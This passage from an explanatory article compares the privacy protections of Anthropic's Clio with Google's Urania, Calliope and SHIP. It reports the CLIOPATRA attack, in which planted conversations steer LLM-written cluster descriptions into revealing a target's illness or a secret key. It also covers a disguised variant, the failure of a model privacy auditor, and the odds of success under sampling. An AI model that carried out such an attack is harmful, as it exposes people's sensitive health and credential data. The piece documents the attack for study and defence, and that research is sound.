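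A model acting as judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored them separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, and some of Urania's were bad. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy described the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

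Liu and colleagues also tried to detect from the descriptions whether one sensitive conversation was among about a hundred. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. The difference is small, and their detector only looked for descriptions that resembled the sensitive conversation, without trying to provoke a leak.

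Urania's guarantee also applies to individual conversations rather than users. If a user discusses the same illness in ten conversations, the limit on what the results can reveal about that user is up to ten times looser, as measured by ε.

### Google's later systems

In November 2026, Google published results from running Urania on real private data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini assistant to create or edit images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, which means that including or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

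That is far stricter than anything in the 2025 experiments, and random sampling helps to explain it. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the sample, and nobody outside knows which ones did, a procedure with budget ε has an effective budget of

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With an ε of 5 and a sample of one conversation in 4,000, ε′ is about 0.036. These figures are only illustrative, because Tucker-Ray and colleagues' short account of their privacy budget gives neither the sampling rate nor the budget before sampling.

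The team's roughly 800 clusters include some specific ones, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". This shows that with millions of conversations, differential privacy can avoid the vague descriptions seen in the earlier experiment. But the team could not check the classifications against the conversations, and they treat their results as a rough guide. They also did not run Clio on the same data, so it is unknown how much detail was lost compared with Clio.

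Two other Google papers, both from October 2026, point to weaknesses in Urania. In *Calliope*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) found that Urania's quality still fell rapidly under strict privacy budgets. Their replacement drops embeddings and has a model propose topics from noisy keyword counts. When the budget is very small, the model relies on its general knowledge of what people might discuss, which produces sensible categories but little new information.

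In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) start from the questions analysts want to answer and publish a table of artificial records with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. At an ε of 1, an AI agent given only the published output correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat with SHIP and 6% with Urania. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test favors SHIP because it rewards answers to questions set in advance. Anthropic built Clio largely to find patterns that nobody had thought to ask about.

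### The CLIOPATRA attack

Liu and colleagues' detector only observed, but in CLIOPATRA, an attack that Annamalai and colleagues published in March 2026, an outsider also adds conversations to the data. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference later accepted the paper. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on CLIOPATRA and also co-wrote the Urania and SHIP papers, which propose two of the alternatives to Clio. Annamalai and colleagues say they chose Clio because it was the only well-documented system of its kind that made strong privacy claims. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not published enough about their systems for anyone to rebuild them.

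In the main experiment, the rebuilt copy of Clio analysed 1,000 WildChat conversations with an average cluster size of 50. Annamalai and colleagues also wrote 100 medical conversations, each based on an invented patient with one of 47 diseases, and attacked them one at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as well as the list of possible diseases, the models in use and the minimum cluster size. The attacker planted conversations that made the cluster description reveal the patient's illness.

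The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 65% with almost perfect precision. That figure is for a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The table gives results for an attacker who names an illness only when a cluster description reveals one.

| Models in the rebuilt Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness | Share of those answers that were correct |
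|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The Claude row is the most relevant to Anthropic's system, although the models were not those of 2024. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Annamalai and colleagues used the newer Sonnet 4.5 to write the descriptions. The attacker was right about all 17 patients for whom the attack gave an answer, whereas a model guessing from age, gender and symptom alone was right about four of them. A perfect score on only 17 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, but the leak is clearly real.

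The paper also gives a figure of 39% for Claude. In that version, the attacker had to name an illness for every patient and guessed when the descriptions gave no clue. Guessing alone was right for 22% of patients.

The attack depends on which details remain after Clio's first step, in which a model summarises each conversation. Claude 3 Haiku, which the original Clio used for this step, left the disease in 49% of the targets' summaries and the age in 22%. Many of these summaries followed Clio's instructions, which ban personal identifiers, because a disease alone does not identify anyone. The harm comes when someone who already knows a few facts about a patient can match those facts to a description and learn the disease. In August 2026, Anthropic listed inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition among the harms it wants to prevent.

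In a later round of the experiment, the privacy auditor failed to flag 163 leaking clusters, despite its 98% score in Anthropic's own test. It gave more than half of them the top score of 5, with the explanation that they contained no names and that ages, genders and symptoms are common.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried a disguised attack, in which the cluster description names the illness but looks like an ordinary topic. When the attacker knew five symptoms, this attack worked on 25% of targets with Claude models, compared with 26% for the open version. The disguise matters because Anthropic's staff now read cluster descriptions before releasing data. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the disguised descriptions look harmless to a human reader, but they measured only how often personal details appeared in them and did not test whether reviewers became suspicious.

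The attack exposed a smaller share of targets when there was more data. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share was 26% in a run on 1,000 conversations, 8% on 10,000 and 2% on 100,000. As the data grew, the planted conversations ended up in the target's cluster less often. Anthropic's published studies use 250,000 conversations or more. If the trend continued, the share there would be below 2%, which is too small to measure in a test with 100 targets. The answers stayed correct even in the largest run, so the few people exposed would be fully exposed.

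The weakness also extends beyond medicine. With Claude models, the attacker recovered a secret access key from 56% of 100 artificial coding conversations. This case was easier, though, because the invented users had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

Annamalai and colleagues then attacked Urania. Its design makes such an attack harder because planted text and another user's summary never appear together in a model's input. They tested a version unfavourable to Urania, in which the keyword list consisted of the possible diseases. With Claude models, the attacker answered correctly 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50. With Qwen, the figures were 51% and 100%.

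Values of ε this high give very weak guarantees. At ε = 25, one conversation could in principle make a result 72 billion times more likely, so the patients' protection came from the noise itself, which sometimes put the wrong disease in the description. Annamalai and colleagues did not test values low enough to give a meaningful guarantee.

In *Research highlight* (2026), the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, called the attack a clever new take on a weakness of k-anonymity known for decades. Desfontaines criticised Anthropic for omitting planted data from its list of risks, but added that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, probably had good internal controls and analysed only a sample. Desfontaines objected that Anthropic's privacy analysis relied on none of these factors and presented Clio as safe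 by design.

### The 2026 pilot and the Imperial audit

Five months later, Anthropic began sharing much more. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), published on 26 August, describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups were a language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied the coding tool Claude Code.

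The researchers tested their questions on WildChat before Anthropic ran the studies for them. Anthropic's staff reviewed the results and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic then published the same cluster data that the researchers received, so anyone can search it for identifiable people.

Before publication, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break the privacy protections. The lab specialises in attacks on supposedly anonymous data and has also studied prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in the text it reads. Its auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They also had the clusters and a written threat model.

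In the threat model, Anthropic assumes a competent, determined outsider with the best available AI models, everything published about the study and any other publicly available information. The attack succeeds if it links a person, small group or organisation to their use of Claude, or reveals a sensitive fact about them. This standard is demanding in most respects, but it covers only attackers who work from the published data.

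According to Anthropic, the auditors could not reidentify any user or find any violation of the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description repeated phrases particular to that software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm, since many unrelated people used the project. Anthropic revised the threat model after giving it to the auditors, and explicitly says in the published version that identifying a tool is not a harm in itself.

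Anthropic still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the auditors' method on future releases. The finding justifies these steps, because wording from an internal company project with enough users could end up in a description in the same way.

Imperial does not appear to have published its own account as of early December 2026, so its detailed methods and the exact strength of its conclusion are unknown. The result is good evidence that the released files contain no obvious leaks, but weaker evidence about Clio's automatic protections, because the auditors saw the files only after Anthropic's staff had reviewed them. The auditors also could not know what they had missed, because they had no list of the people they should have been able to find, unlike the CLIOPATRA experiments, which had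 a correct answer to check against for every patient.

### How practical is it to plant conversations?

The audit could not test CLIOPATRA, because the attack depends on planting conversations and the ones in the audit had already taken place. Anthropic considers the attack "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates of a sample only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review.

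Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access changes this, because an outside researcher, or a friend of one, may know the study's question in advance and have a reason to look for a particular person. Anthropic treats dishonest researchers and people who plant conversations as separate threats, and does not discuss someone who does both. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

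They had earlier reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. The pilot kept the system closed to outsiders but made its output public.

Some studies are also easier to predict than Anthropic's argument assumes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) includes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week not long before the elections. The company had also studied political use before the 2024 elections, so an attacker could have guessed the subject and the rough date. The Economic Index now samples conversations every day, so an attacker targeting it would not need to guess the week.

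An attacker could also produce enough conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, that collect Claude's answers to train competing models. Anthropic says that new defences have cut the amount of data these campaigns collect by 90% to 99%. But the campaigns save their operators years of expensive development, and few people would pay as much to find out about one person's illness.

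Sampling is a better reason for doubt, because it can exclude the target's conversation as well as reduce the number of planted ones. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, and an attacker needs 500 planted conversations in the sample. The attacker can plant 500,000 and expect about 500 to be sampled. But if the target discussed the illness in only one conversation, there is a 99.9% chance that it is not in the sample, however many conversations the attacker plants.

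In the CLIOPATRA experiments, the target's conversation was always in the data. If the 2% success rate from the largest run applied whenever the target was sampled, the attacker's overall chance would be 1 in 50,000. A higher minimum cluster size would reduce that chance further, because Clio describes each cluster from 50 summaries. In a cluster of 500, the target's summary would have a one in ten chance of being among them.

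The protection is weaker for people who return to the same subject. Someone who had 100 conversations about an illness during the sampling period would have about a 10% chance that at least one was in the sample. An attacker can also try again with each new study, and Anthropic hopes to run more.
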